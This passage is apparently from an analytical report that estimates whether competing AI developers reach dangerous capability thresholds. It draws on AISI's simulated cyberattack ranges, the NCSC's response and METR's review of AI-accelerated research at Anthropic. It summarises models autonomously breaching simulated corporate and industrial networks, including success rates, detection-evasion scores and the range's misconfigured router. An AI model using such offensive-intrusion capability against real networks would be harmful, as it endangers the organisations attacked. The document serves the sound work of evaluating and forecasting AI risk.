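However, Anthropic may have had a real lead that AISI's first comparison did not show. Epoch AI found that the earlier of Mythos Preview's two versions was very close to GPT-5.5, while the later one, which Anthropic gave to its partners in April, was much better at writing exploits. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the companies were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference. The later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Epoch recorded every other model at 0 of 10 on Cooling Tower.

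Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. If it and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap of 6 to 3 or larger would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result and Epoch's wider set of benchmarks are stronger evidence. In tests by XBOW, a security company, Mythos Preview found about 92% of vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 about 88%. But XBOW thought a GPT-5.5 agent given more time would often match or beat Mythos Preview for less money.

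The surprise in April therefore seems to have had two parts. Both companies' models rose well above Claude Opus 4.6's 16 steps at about the same time, which suggests that the shared level rose. The newer Mythos Preview then went further than GPT-5.5, which looks like Anthropic's own offset. Our calculation makes the same division, but we can make it here only because a second developer's model was tested so soon.

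Anthropic's forecast looks less wrong if "similar" means similar to the newer version, but OpenAI still took less than the minimum of six months. By the start of September it had Astra, which had a perfect score on ExploitBench.

### Zero Energy, December 2026

After Mythos Preview, AISI built harder simulations. It spent five months on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found no complete route when it reviewed the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. To succeed, a model must recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password from the best-protected part of the network.

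AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported. On 1 December it announced that two had:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

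An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI, which made all three models, had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity, so in this case its own levels agree with AISI's result.

The test was easier than AISI intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, although they had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords, the software lacked the latest security updates, and no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack. Yet AISI considers the results a floor, because a larger budget, better tools or a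 human helper could improve them.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra, the newer model, averaged 100% on short network attack tasks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. They were almost equal at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

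A long attack can magnify these modest differences on short tasks. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time completes the attack in 54% of attempts, while a model that succeeds 85% of the time completes it in only 4%. These figures are illustrative, and real models can often go back and retry. But a model that never solves Zero Energy could still be only a few months behind one that always does.

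### What Zero Energy suggests about other developers

AISI planned to test other companies' models but had not reported any results for them by 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. We can therefore predict the remaining Zero Energy results before they are known.

The result was a large surprise because AISI had expected the test to last the year. We were also already unsure of the models' shared level of capability, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had recently departed from the cyber trend. Both are reasons to revise our estimate of that level substantially. But the two Astra models shouldn't count as two independent results, because both are OpenAI's.

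The Astra models succeeded at Zero Energy every time, so we don't know how far they are above the level it requires. A very wide margin could mean either that everyone has advanced or that OpenAI has found something its competitors lack. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that OpenAI's models improved quickly after July, but it fits both explanations equally well.

AISI announced the result in December because that was when it had finished the test, but OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by the beginning of September. A competitor's model from November has had at least two more months of general progress, so we should compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra rather than GPT-6 Astra.

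Anthropic is the obvious candidate to follow. Its Claude Fable 5.2, from November, has an ECI of 174, the highest on record, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. That is at the top of the interval Epoch's line gave for a record-setting model that week, though later refits of the index can shift scores by a few points. Anthropic was also the first company whose model completed The Last Ones. Even before hearing about Astra, an outsider should have given Anthropic's newest models a good chance of solving Zero Energy. For companies whose models trailed on both general and cyber tests, the chance starts lower, and even a large increase after the news about Astra may leave it below one half.

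If AISI finds that models from two or three other companies, all finished before December, solve Zero Energy in most attempts, the advance was probably shared. If models with general scores as high as Astra's keep failing, OpenAI probably did something of its own, such as more training on cyberattacks. A single further test could considerably change how likely each explanation seems. For illustration, suppose we think the two equally likely, and that a comparable model would solve the test with 80% probability if the advance was shared and 10% if it was OpenAI's alone. One success would raise the probability of a shared advance to 89%, and one failure would lower it to 18%.

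Later results could also mislead us. AISI plans to correct the misconfigured router, which will make the next version harder. A competitor that fails that version may be as capable as Astra was on the original, so AISI would need to test Astra on the new version too. AISI has also published a technical report on how the models got in, so a model trained after December might succeed partly because the report was in its training data.

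### The NCSC's response

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, didn't wait for those tests before publishing the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day of AISI's announcement. Help Net Security reported that he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He also cautioned that AISI had not shown that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

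Haigh then extended the result to models nobody has tested. He took AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and concluded that open models with abilities like Astra's will probably arrive during 2027. That lag ends between January and March if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, or between March and May if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November.

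This forecast is based on an average lag, and AISI has warned that such lags may not hold after a sudden jump. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed the attack in The Last Ones in July, three to four months after Mythos Preview's announcement, but in only one of ten attempts. An open model may likewise solve Zero Energy once by spring without matching Astra, which solved it every time.

Haigh's advice is useful whether the forecast is right or slightly early. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or before as probably out of date, to install security updates within hours, and to remove systems from the internet that don't need to be there. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as acknowledging that none of this is new. These steps do little harm if competitors are further behind than expected, so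 the NCSC could reasonably recommend them on weaker evidence than an authority would need to stop a training run.

### AI research at Anthropic, autumn 2026

The fourth case concerns a model's ability to speed up the development of further models. From August to October 2026, METR examined this inside Anthropic, with access to confidential data, staff interviews and the scores of unreleased models. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

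METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the annual rise in the company's scores had gone from about 15 points to about 29. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, although AI was mainly assisting human researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

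Whether this amounts to a crossing is less clear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as reading the evidence to mean that by the autumn Anthropic had passed its separate threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders therefore have two uncertain observations, the kind of evidence Jeffrey's rule is meant for.

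They also have to judge without most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

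To judge other developers, we would need the missing details, which would show whether the speedup comes from something OpenAI and Google may also have, such as a very capable coding model, or from something only Anthropic knows. The redactions are weak evidence that at least part of it is known only to Anthropic, which would have little reason to hide what its competitors already do. But companies are secretive by habit, and Anthropic may not know what its competitors have found.

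### What other companies' scores add

METR's figures give reason to doubt that the whole speedup is real, let alone that other companies share it. According to Globaia, METR estimates from benchmark scores that progress was 1.9 times the earlier pace with Anthropic's models alone, and 1.4 times with other companies' models added. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025 and made some of its later gains by catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or the other companies may have tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

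The public index offers a rough check. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been level in October 2025 and only Anthropic had then sped up, from 15 points a year to 29, Anthropic would have been about 12 points ahead ten months later. In Epoch AI's table for 2 August 2026, the companies' best released models were 0.8 points apart. OpenAI may have sped up too, Anthropic may have started from behind, or most of Anthropic's gains may have been in models it had not released.

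The last possibility is a real one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and thezvi argues that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. METR saw these models' unpublished scores. Outsiders didn't learn until nearly four months after 15 July that the models Anthropic had on that date might have crossed a threshold.

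We can therefore infer fairly firmly from METR's assessment that other developers' best released models may be a poor guide to what they have in training. The assessment is also some reason to raise our estimate of how quickly those models are improving. We can't tell from it whether any of them has crossed a threshold for AI research, because METR examined only Anthropic.

### Developers who did not follow

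In two of the four cases, another company soon reported something similar:

| First result | Next result from another developer | Gap | Did the later model exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, biology, 22 May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 8 weeks | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 30 April 2026 | 23 days | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic's models, AI research, 5 November 2026 | None reported | Open | Unknown |
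| The two Astra models, Zero Energy, 1 December 2026 | None reported | Open | Probably, if Anthropic's newest models can do it |

The table makes following look more common than it is because it lists only the fastest follower. Of the nine developers in Epoch's August table, three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot) had models that completed the attack in The Last Ones by the end of July. The open models from Z.ai and DeepSeek that AISI tested performed only about as well as closed models from before Mythos Preview.

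Google and Meta also seem to have been behind in the spring, though the evidence comes from a different test. On CyScenarioBench, which also requires a complete attack, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2% and both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark at 0%. Gemini 3 Pro was an older model, but Meta released Muse Spark the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which makes it the better comparison. Anyone who concluded on 7 April that every frontier developer's newest model could carry out such an attack would have been wrong about Meta.

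There is less evidence about Alibaba and xAI. Within four months, three of the nine developers had a model that could complete the attack, and at least four probably did not. The developer that followed within weeks was the closest to Anthropic in general ability. We would expect this pattern if developers have much in common but also have substantial offsets of their own.

Some leads lasted longer than the headlines suggested. In June, two months after the announcement, Epoch AI still considered Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. In December, three months after building the first model able to solve Zero Energy, OpenAI was still the only company with a published success on it. We can't tell how much of that second lead was real, because nobody had published a competitor's result.

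### Why four cases can't calibrate the calculation

To calibrate the calculation, we would collect many cases in which it gave, say, a 30% chance, and check whether the untested model had crossed in about 30% of them. We have only four cases, two of them unfinished, which is too few. If a competitor follows in two cases out of two, the exact 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 16% to 100%. To estimate that frequency to within ten percentage points, we might need about a hundred independent cases.

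Two completed cases are too few to distinguish between quite different estimates of how likely a follower is. Our earlier example with five untested runs gave a 66% chance that at least one was over the threshold. If that chance applied to both cases, both would have a follower 44% of the time. If the chance were 90%, both would have one 81% of the time. The followers in both cases are therefore evidence for 90% over 66% by less than two to one.

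The cases aren't independent either. Anthropic or OpenAI came first in all of them, two concern cyberattacks that the same institute simulated, and three happened within eight months. A jump in the shared level in early 2026 could have affected all of those three.

We also noticed these cases because they were striking. If a company crosses a threshold and no competitor comes near it for a year, there may be no second announcement to write about. Almost any competitor will follow eventually, so a fair count of how often competitors follow needs a deadline set in advance.

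Progress was faster than Anthropic and AISI forecast. Anthropic expected a competitor to take six to 18 months to release a model like Mythos Preview, and AISI expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026. It is too early to judge the NCSC's forecast that open models will have abilities like Astra's during 2027.
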